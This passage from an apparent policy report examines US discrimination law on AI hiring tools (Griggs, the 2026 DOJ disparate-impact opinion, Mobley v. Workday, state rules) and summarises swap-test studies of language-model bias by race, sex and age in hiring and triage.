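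A rejected man may also find the government more receptive to his claim. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, has encouraged White men to sue companies over diversity programmes. It also quotes a labour economist who sees more employers analysing how their practices affect White men specifically. An employer whose tool favoured women as strongly as Claude 3 Haiku did in Gao and colleagues' study would face a plausible claim from the rejected men, regardless of its views on correcting for past discrimination.

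Ames also limits how an employer can fix a problem. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs based on race or sex. If a swap test shows a three-point penalty for Black names, adding three points to every Black applicant's score would probably break that rule, but removing names from the résumés before the tool scores them would not.

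### Why disparate impact needs other evidence

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing test score for its better jobs. In North Carolina in 1960, 34 percent of White men and 12 percent of Black men had finished high school. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled the requirements unlawful because they excluded Black applicants and the company had not shown that they related to the work.

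A swap test of Duke Power's diploma rule would have found no difference in outcomes, because the rule rejects an applicant without a diploma whatever their name.

Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Its three steps are a disparity caused by a particular practice, the employer's justification, and a less discriminatory alternative. To justify the practice, the employer must show that it is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".

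An impact ratio from invented matched pairs does not meet the claimant's first burden, because it contains no information about the people who actually applied. Once real data have revealed a disparity, a swap test can help separate the part caused by names from the rest. Suppose a tool advances 50 percent of White applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants. A tester reruns the Black applicants' résumés under White names, and 38 percent advance. The names account for 3 of the 15 points. The other 12 must have other causes, such as differences in experience or a penalty for career gaps, and the claimant has to link them to a specific practice. With a language model, she may be unable to identify the criterion responsible, but under the statute she can challenge the whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

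The test is more useful when the parties argue about alternatives. A claimant could run the real applications through the tool with and without the instruction to penalise career gaps, and compare the selection rates. This borrows the method of a swap test but changes a criterion instead of a name. She would also need evidence that the altered tool picks good employees as well as the original does.

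An employer cannot defeat a disparate-impact claim with a clean swap test. The test shows that the tool ignores names, but under Griggs an employer can be liable without discriminating on purpose.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC and the Justice Department dropped the theory. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a formal opinion written at the EEOC's request.

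The opinion's central argument is that nearly every hiring practice disadvantages some group, so an employer who can be sued over the numbers alone will try to change them. The employer may do so by taking race into account, which the Constitution forbids the government to encourage. The opinion relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded a promotion exam after White firefighters outperformed others on it, and the Supreme Court ruled that discarding it was itself disparate treatment. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to require a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

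The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way to detect probable discriminatory intent. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. A claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well. The Justice Department told employers that they need not fear liability for using aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores simply because groups get different results.

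Opponents replied within weeks. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the objections of a group of former EEOC leaders. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. They also object that the Justice Department relied heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in Ricci, which no other justice joined, and that Callais was about race-based congressional districts. The group calls disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated tools.

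Under existing law the critics have the better case, because *Griggs* imposed liability despite a finding of no intent and Congress adopted the doctrine twenty years later. The 1991 statute also ties the concept of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, but the Office of Legal Counsel quotes its demanding version of that concept from *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, which the Supreme Court decided the next day. The phrase itself comes from a 1988 opinion that only four justices joined. The government's argument is stronger as a prediction of how the law may change. Legal scholars told Bloomberg Government that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion lays the ground for asking the present Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

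Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Agencies are behaving as if it binds them all. In July the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the 1978 selection guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, from its regulations.

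The EEOC is also withdrawing those guidelines. Its July agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The plan had reached White House review by October. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the EEOC put the record-keeping rules and the interpretive parts into separate initiatives. Employers may therefore still have to keep the applicant data used in disparate-impact cases after the guidance on interpreting it is withdrawn.

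None of this binds a court or changes the statute. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* notes that private plaintiffs can still sue under the 1991 provisions and states can enforce their own laws. In practice, losing the EEOC matters a great deal because it can investigate a company before anyone sues, while a private applicant must find a lawyer and pay for a statistical expert. Age claims are a partial exception to both the argument and the law, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left them alone. The Constitution requires special justification for distinctions based on race but not for those based on age.

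The retreat from disparate-impact liability leaves swap tests in a stronger position than comparisons of selection rates. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one factor from which to infer intentional discrimination, but it objects mainly that innocent causes could explain a disparity. A matched pair rules out most of those causes, and no employer could argue that preferring one name to another is job-related.

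### Can a tester sue?

To sue in an American court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. The organisations most likely to run a good swap test have no rejected application of their own, so they may have trouble showing one.

Testers won their most important victory in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). An agent told a Black tester that no apartments were available and told a White tester about vacancies. Neither wanted to rent. The Supreme Court allowed the Black tester to sue because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, and the agent had lied to her. The White tester had been told the truth and could not sue on that ground. The Court also let a fair-housing group sue because the discrimination had allegedly disrupted its counselling work and drained its resources.

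Title VII contains no comparable right to information about vacancies, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether testers who apply for jobs can sue. In 1994 the court in Washington, D.C., held that testers sent to an employment agency could not, mainly because they were unlikely to suffer the same harm again and the law then gave them no damages for past harm. It let their organisation's suit continue, but did not count the cost of the testing as an injury, because the group had chosen to spend the money. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the court in Chicago decided that two Black women could sue under Title VII over receptionist jobs they had never intended to accept. The judges reasoned that an employer who treats a tester worse because of her race harms her whether or not she wants the job.

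That reasoning could cover two real people who apply through an employer's website and receive different answers from its AI tool. The employer has still rejected one of them, and it should not matter that software did the sorting. The reasoning extends much less easily to 5,000 invented résumés, because the invented applicants have suffered no injury and the researcher who created them has not applied for a job.

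An organisation could claim that discovering the bias forced it to divert staff from other work, as the housing group did in *Havens*. The Supreme Court made this claim harder in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), which held that a group cannot create standing by spending money to gather information and oppose a defendant's conduct. The Court also described *Havens* as an unusual case that it had been careful not to extend.

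A group that finds a consistent penalty can still publish the result, give it to a rejected applicant's lawyer, or take it to the EEOC, where any commissioner can file a charge even if no applicant has complained. A state civil rights agency may also investigate.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A closely watched American case on AI hiring began without a swap test. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected each time. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, alleging disparate impact by race, age and disability.

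Anti-discrimination law mostly regulates employers, and Workday was not the employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley, who is suing Workday, argues that the company acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be liable on this basis if its customers had handed over the traditional job of rejecting candidates, because it would then be doing more than supplying a tool like a spreadsheet. Mobley said that one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. The judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, so the case centred on disparate impact.

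In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants. The group, as described in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, consists of people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Although each customer chooses its own settings, the judge reasoned that the applicants had all faced one policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this decision as a low bar, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) calls the decision the first of two steps. After discovery, employers typically ask the court to break up the group, and the judge then examines much more closely whether its members belong together.

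The case has moved slowly since. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, employment lawyer Bussing summed up a March 2026 order as "not much, carry on." In June 2026 Workday argued that California's civil rights law did not cover applicants' claims over jobs outside the state. Law360 reports that the judge called this "odd" at a hearing because it would leave a Californian company subject to the laws of all fifty states. She soon ruled that Workday must face the California claims too (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). A hearing on class certification is set for 9 March 2027.

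The court has refused to order Workday to disclose its customers' applicant data. This is a serious obstacle for a disparate-impact claim, which depends on the selection rates of real applicants. The plaintiffs could try to get records from customers one at a time, but that would be slow and expensive, and the data could come in many different forms.

A swap test might fill part of the gap. An expert with access to Workday's software could change graduation dates to make applicants seem older and repeat the test under the settings of several large customers. If the penalty for age appeared under all of them, that would support the claim that the applicants faced a common policy. If it appeared under only some, Workday could argue that its customers were responsible and that the applicants should not proceed as a group. But the test would mainly be evidence of disparate treatment by age, and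 the plaintiffs would still have to link it to the disparity they allege. They would also need a court order to access the software.

Appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims over age under federal law. The appeals court that covers California has not adopted that rule, so the Workday plaintiffs could win there on a claim that would fail in Chicago.

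### State law

States can regulate hiring tools regardless of what federal agencies do, and their rules differ mainly in how they use testing. New York City requires private employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using a hiring tool, but none of the four states below does.

California has gone furthest in giving anti-bias testing legal weight. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. They make such testing, or the lack of it, relevant to both claims and defences. A court can consider the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them. Employers must keep the systems' data for at least four years. The regulations also define an employer's agent broadly enough that a vendor can qualify, which resembles the theory in Mobley.

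An employer in California would probably gain more from a swap test on its own job criteria, repeated after each change of model, than from a vendor's certificate. It can't expect the test to settle a case, because California law also covers disparate impact. If the employer found that the model penalized a protected group and did nothing, the test record would be the applicant's best evidence.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also bars them from using postcodes as a stand-in for such a group, and requires them to tell applicants and employees when they use AI for these purposes. The law does not require employers to test their systems or give a defence to those who do. Because the law covers discriminatory effects,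 a swap test addresses only part of an employer's legal exposure. Swapping the applicant's address instead of the name would be a sensible way to test compliance with the postcode rule.

In December 2025, New Jersey moved in the opposite direction from the federal government when its Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules cover automated hiring tools. An employer who relies on the Justice Department's opinion and stops checking selection rates could therefore be liable in New Jersey for a practice that no federal agency would challenge.

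Colorado came closest to requiring tests with its 2024 AI law, which would have made firms that use AI for important decisions take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and complete annual impact assessments. Firms that followed the law's procedures would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, and in December 2025 the White House singled it out in an order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI rules. In 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that focuses on notice, the correction of personal data and human review. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

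Federal law gives employers a modest incentive to run swap tests. Under *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), a company that makes good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII can avoid punitive damages for a manager's discriminatory decisions. Regularly running swap tests and fixing any disparities they reveal would be good evidence of such efforts. Many employers commission sensitive tests through their lawyers to keep the results confidential, but an employer that uses the tests in its defence will generally have to disclose them, including unfavourable results.

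## What have swap tests of language models found?

Changing the name on a job application usually changes a language model's callback rate by a few percentage points or less. Most recent models favour women and candidates with Black names. Findings differ on which groups GPT-3.5, an older model, favours. Researchers have only partly explained why newer models favour the groups they do.

### Fourteen models and one question

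Gao and colleagues put their yes-or-no question to fourteen models from eight developers. They sampled 6,007 job advertisements from a commercial database to match the large companies in Kline and colleagues' field experiment, and dropped one with missing details. Every model judged the same 24,024 pairs of Black and White names. A second test compared men and women with names of the same race, using 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models.

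The table gives each callback gap in percentage points and the group it favours. Brackets mark gaps that are not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. (The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in 2025.)

| Model | Year | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 2.12 White | 1.92 men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | (0.35 Black) | 5.80 women |
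| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 0.61 Black | 1.85 women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 3.01 Black | 0.84 women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | (0.16 Black) | 0.53 women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | (0.37 Black) | (0.03 women) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | (0.16 Black) | 0.68 women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 1.04 Black | 2.12 women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 0.70 Black | 0.41 women |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | (0.40 Black) | not tested |
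| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 1.04 Black | 0.63 women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | (0.14 Black) | (0.11 men) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 0.67 Black | (0.18 women) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 1.60 Black | 0.67 women |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations. GPT-3.5 is the only model that favours White names or men. Seven of the thirteen newer models clearly favour Black names, and nine of the twelve tested for sex clearly favour women. The samples were large enough that the results are informative even for models without a clear gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the 95 percent interval for the race gap runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black names to 0.21 points in favour of White names, so a large bias in this test is very unlikely.

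The evidence for a change between generations is weaker, since only one model is from 2023. The authors also suggest that developers have since moved towards neutrality, but their evidence is mainly GPT-5.4 mini. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Meta released the two Llama models four months apart, yet their race gaps are 3.01 and 0.16 points, so size or training may matter as much as date.

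The paper also reports that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, and interprets this as a sign of a common cause. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3, but it drops to roughly zero without GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favours women but shows no clear racial preference, and Llama 3.1 8B strongly favours Black names but only modestly favours women.

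In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-oss-120b called back 13 percent of candidates in the race test and 45 percent in the sex test, though both tests used the same advertisements and the same method of building candidates. Most other models' rates were nearly the same in both tests. The researchers don't explain the difference, and they did not run the same prompts twice to check whether the model's answers were stable.

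### Compared with human employers

GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 percentage points is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. The relative gaps differ because GPT-3.5 called back 91 percent of all candidates, while the employers contacted about 24 percent. Candidates with White names were only about 2 percent more likely than those with Black names to get a callback from GPT-3.5, compared with 9 percent for the employers. But GPT-3.5 rejected candidates with Black names about 27 percent more often than those with White names, compared with only about 3 percent for the employers.

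Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared models and employers by the ratio of success rates between groups. In the earlier field experiments they pooled, employers gave Black applicants 32 percent fewer positive responses than White applicants, disabled applicants 41 percent fewer than others, and women 4 percent more than men. The models selected Black candidates 9 percent more often, disabled candidates 6 percent less often and women 13 percent more often. The 32 percent gap is close to the 2004 result from Boston and Chicago. The contrast between models and employers on race would be much smaller if the comparison used the 2022 experiment, in which employers contacted Black applicants about 8 percent less often.

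### Three studies of GPT-3.5

If GPT-3.5 simply reproduced the prejudices of human employers, other hiring tests should show the same preferences. Two large studies found something different.

Gaebler and colleagues could not get usable impact ratios from their 801 real teaching applications in Texas because the racial and ethnic groups were too small. About 360 of the applicants were Black and 310 White, and GPT-3.5 gave its top rating to 23 percent of the pool. Even if it had treated Black and White applicants identically, an impact ratio based on top ratings could easily have fallen anywhere between about 0.76 and 1.32. The uncertainty was greater for Hispanic applicants, who numbered only about 80.

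For their swap test, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of sex and four racial groups, by changing the name, title and pronouns throughout the résumé and interview transcript. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities and removed remarks such as a mention of a husband. GPT-3.5 rated women above men and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above White ones. It did so even when the researchers replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, so it was probably not just matching teachers to pupils by race.

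The published version, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, expanded the test from eight models to eleven and found the same slight preferences overall. According to its *Supplemental Material*, these preferences amounted to a few percentage points in hiring rates and were largest when only top-rated candidates counted as hired. The models included Claude 2 and Claude Instant, both from 2023, so a preference for minority candidates predates 2024. The supplement also reports impact ratios for the real applicants under all eleven models. Almost every model would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off, partly because strict models pass few people, which makes their ratios unstable.

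The other study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. It gave each résumé one name at random, as the field experiments did, so it was not strictly a swap test. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men. Compared with White men, White women scored 0.22 points higher, Black women 0.38 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

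| Study | GPT-3.5's task | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no on invented candidates | Favoured White names | Favoured men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating of 1 to 5 for real teaching applications | Favoured minority candidates | Favoured women |
| An and colleagues | Score of 0 to 100 for invented résumés | Favoured Black women, penalised Black men | Favoured women |

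The three studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they tested different parts of the applicant pool. GPT-3.5 accepted 91 percent of the candidates in Gao and colleagues' test, so a name could change the decision only for the weakest. An and colleagues estimated hiring rates at a cut-off of 80 points, which about 35 percent of candidates reached. Compared with similar White men, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired at that cut-off, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. A model could penalise Black names among weak candidates and favour them among strong ones, but nobody has tested whether GPT-3.5 does.

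The scores also show why an auditor should examine race and sex together. The average Black candidate scored only 0.07 points below the average White one, because the penalty for Black men and the advantage for Black women nearly cancelled out. In the published five-model version of the study, the differences amounted to about 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that all five models favoured women and most of them penalised Black men.

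The groups a model favours can also depend on the task. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice on matters such as negotiating the price of a car. The advice was systematically worse for names associated with women and racial minorities, and worst for names associated with Black women. In Gaebler and colleagues' hiring test, by contrast, the models, including GPT-4, generally favoured women and racial minorities.

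### The older result in favour of White names

The figure most often quoted as evidence that AI hiring tools discriminate against Black applicants comes from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested embedding models, the kind that hiring products use to rank résumés by similarity to a job description. They made more than three million comparisons and found that the models favored White names in 85.1 percent of tests and Black names in 8.6 percent, with no difference in the rest.

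The 85.1 percent is the share of statistical tests in which White names did better, not the share of places that White applicants won. With so many comparisons, a tiny but consistent difference in similarity would also produce a high share. Such a difference can matter to a candidate near the cut-off, but its effect on hiring depends on how closely the candidates' similarity scores are bunched and how many candidates go forward.

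A hiring product may use both an embedding model and a chat model. Even if the chat model slightly favours applicants with Black names, the embedding model could rank them lower before the chat model processes their applications.

### Could the tests have found bias?

The studies differ in how well they checked that their tests could detect bias.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) first confirmed that three current models rated better candidates higher. It then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the instructions and adding the kind of language employers use about cultural fit. Differences by race and sex remained very small throughout. The models rated candidates who seemed more experienced higher, but mostly because of how the researchers had built the résumés, not because of age. One model, whose weights are public, also responded to a few explicit signals of minority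 status. The attempt to provoke bias makes this null result more convincing than one from a single prompt, though it covers only three models.

A model that ignores the résumé may well ignore the name too, and so show no bias in a swap test. Checking that the model recognises good candidates rules out this explanation. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models that looked unbiased could not really assess competence. Wilson and Caliskan made a similar check and found that résumés from the right occupation matched a job description more closely than others did. Even when a model passes such a check, the analysis may be too weak to detect a small bias. Gao and colleagues had no planted control to rule this out, but their intervals are narrow.

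Gaebler and colleagues confirmed that the models recognised the intended race and sex. They also found in advance that ratings of the same application varied by about half a point between runs, and judged their sample large enough to detect differences of 0.1 points.

### Emergency triage

Outside hiring, the gaps can be larger and harder to interpret. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to triage emergency patients, or sort them by urgency, from level 1 (resuscitation) to level 5 (not urgent). They built 9,346 patient descriptions from the records of a Boston hospital and added invented first names. They then made a second version of each, changing the patient's sex and first name but keeping the symptoms, vital signs and medication the same. A flip here means the two versions received different levels.

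In another condition, the researchers removed the name, age and sex from every description.

| Model | Pairs that flipped | Pairs that flipped with name, age and sex removed | Women rated less urgent per man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
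| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews decided beforehand to treat a flip rate above 5 percent as more than random variation, and all five models exceeded it. They measured the noise floor directly only for Gemini, by running 500 descriptions twice, and found that 0.4 percent of the ratings changed. The middle column gives a rough floor for the others, because the two versions should be practically identical once the name, age and sex are removed. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron flipped about as often, or more often, without those details, so their flip rates are mostly evidence of instability. Nemotron could give the same patient a different level on more than half of its attempts, which would be a good reason not to use it in a hospital, regardless of any sex bias.

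DeepSeek's bias is still real, because its flips went against women more than twice as often as against men, and the imbalance disappeared when the researchers removed the identifying details. If each flip counts against one sex or the other, the gap is about 4.4 percentage points against women for DeepSeek, 1.7 points against women for Gemini, and 1.8 points against men for Nemotron.

The researchers also compared how often each model put women and men in the two most urgent levels. The difference was at most 2.4 percentage points for any model, within the 5-point margin they had set as acceptable. A hospital that looked only at these rates would have missed the problem with DeepSeek.

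Further tests on Gemini and DeepSeek showed that the same bias can have different triggers in different models. DeepSeek rated women as less urgent when only the word for the patient's sex changed. Gemini showed no preference until the name changed as well, so an auditor who swapped only the stated sex would have missed its bias.

### Why do newer models favour women and Black candidates?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text (pre-training), then use examples and feedback to make it follow instructions and behave acceptably (post-training). Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced patterns in its training text and that post-training has since pushed models in the opposite direction. This is conjecture, because they tested only finished models. Gaebler and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis. VoxDev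 suggests, without testing either idea, that developers may have overcompensated or that text from the internet may overrepresent certain social views.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides indirect support for overcompensation. Törnberg put names from different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies and asked 19 models 39 yes-or-no questions about each person. All 19 were more likely to call the person hireable under a Black name than under a White one, by 3.1 points on average. But 18 were less likely to call the person self-disciplined under the Black name, by an average of 6 points. Törnberg argues that developers may have corrected the judgement that auditors check most often without correcting the underlying stereotypes. The results fit this explanation, but he had no access to the models' training.

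Wang, Shen and Thaler tested this more directly by comparing ten models before and after post-training, using candidates whose race, sex and disability were stated outright. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and worsened the penalty for disability. This is strong evidence that post-training affects how models respond to these traits. But the models already favoured women and Black candidates slightly before post-training, by about 3 and 2 percent, so the results don't support the idea of a reversal.

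Part of the increase may reflect the models learning to do the task. Before post-training, they hardly responded to qualifications, so they had little basis for preferring anyone. Post-training made their responses to qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as strong, nearly as large an increase as for race and sex.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made the same comparison with a different set of ten models, using names to signal race and sex and graduation dates to signal age. The average shift towards Black and female applicants was small and varied between models. It may be smaller than in the other study because a name is a weaker signal than a stated race. The change in age bias was clearer, with eight of the ten models becoming less likely to choose older applicants. In the Olmo 3 models, whose developer publishes versions from each stage of training, this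 bias appeared when the models learned from example answers. That stage also did the most to improve their judgement of qualifications, so the age bias may be a side effect of useful training.

Post-training is therefore the best-supported cause of the preferences in newer models. Nobody has shown why GPT-3.5 favoured White names in one test, or that a change in training explains why its successors differ.

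### What a regulator should expect

Of the 27 gaps in Gao and colleagues' tables, 18 are smaller than 1 percentage point and only 4 are larger than 2. An audit with a few hundred pairs would miss most of these gaps, so a regulator that accepted one would be approving a model because the sample was too small to reveal them. Larger gaps appeared in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), where four models became biased when the researchers made the hiring scenario more realistic, by as much as 11 percent in favour of interviewing Black candidates.

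A regulator also cannot assume which group a model will disadvantage. A test that looks only for discrimination against women and minorities would have passed Claude 3 Haiku, which had the largest gap in the table. Disabled and older applicants still do worse in several of these studies, so regulators cannot assume that newer models have solved the problem for minorities. Most of the evidence comes from American names and jobs. *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (2026) found some bias in all four models it tested on Dutch hiring decisions, but European regulators would need tests using the names and groups relevant to their own countries.

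Small gaps can matter more when many employers use similar models. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied widely between companies, so an applicant rejected by one might do better at the next. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made the ten models' decisions more alike and raised the share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. That share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups, mainly because of age. A regulator who audits one employer at a time could find a modest gap at each and miss that many employers are rejecting the same applicants.

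## What kinds of discrimination does a swap test miss?

Suppose a screening tool ignores names and advances all applicants who hold a certain credential and no others. If 60 percent of one group's applicants hold it and 40 percent of another's, the impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. The flip rate in a swap test would still be zero, as it would for Duke Power's diploma rule, so the test would give nobody a reason to ask whether the job requires the credential.

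A tester can get part of the way by swapping the credential instead of the name. With a language model the effect will rarely be all or nothing. If the credential raises an applicant's chance of advancing by 20 percentage points in both groups, it accounts for a gap of

20 points × (0.60 − 0.40) = 4 points

An experiment on invented résumés can supply the first number. The share of each group that holds the credential has to come from actual applicants, so the employer needs applicant records that include race and sex.

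### Four million applications and no names

Outsiders rarely get such records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a hiring vendor that could not edit or veto the research. They cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants to these positions played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database did. The models recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, an average of 58 percent per position. The researchers treat not being recommended as close to a rejection, since a typical position drew about 2,400 applications and no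 recruiter could read them all. The models scored gameplay instead of résumés, so there was no name to swap, and they were not language models.

Across all positions, the tools recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, and the ratios for Hispanic and Asian applicants are higher. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar analysis and found nothing to prompt scrutiny.

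Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For Black applicants they had enough data on 772 positions, and 10.6 percent of these, or 82, showed adverse impact after correction for multiple comparisons. Those 82 positions were popular: they drew 25.9 percent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3 percent of positions showed adverse impact, and they drew 14.7 percent of applications. Had these positions recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. (Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, gives the 26 percent as a share of Black applicants. It is a share of their applications;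 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.)

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained to Dunham how averaging can hide such gaps. She asked readers to imagine a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Black rate / White rate |
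|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.40 |
| Finance | 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Both | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Pooling can hide gaps even when they all run in the same direction. If a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with a ratio of 0.70 and the rest to positions with a ratio of 0.97, the pooled ratio would be about 0.90, provided White applicants did equally well at both. Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. Only architecture and engineering had a ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants across eight positions.

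Bommasani and colleagues therefore want auditors to calculate ratios for each position. New York City's guidance does not ask for this, and its worked example appears to merge the records of several employers. But a single position often has few applicants from a given group. Suppose a tool recommends 58 percent of White applicants and 46 percent of Black applicants for a position that attracts many White applicants but only 30 Black ones. The difference would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. An auditor who tests each position separately will miss many real gaps unless the employer keeps several years of data.

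About 60 percent of applicants in the study had no recorded race. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated theirs, so they expect their counts to be too low. The ratios could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race play the games differently from those who don't.

The study also cannot establish that any employer broke the law. The researchers did not know how well the applicants would have done the jobs, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap. The company did try to remove bias from each model, and researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected had been trained under a constraint meant to do this. A model can satisfy such a constraint on its training data and still produce a gap among later applicants. That may have happened here, but nobody has tested the explanation. Résumé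 screeners built on language models could have a quite different rate of adverse impact, but they too can produce large racial gaps without receiving applicants' names.

The same records show individuals being rejected repeatedly, as Bone and colleagues found with language models. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them. If four tools had each rejected 42 percent of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3 percent. That comparison is rough, but the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and also found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce. When they applied the same analysis to Kline and colleagues' field experiment, the employers' decisions looked independent.

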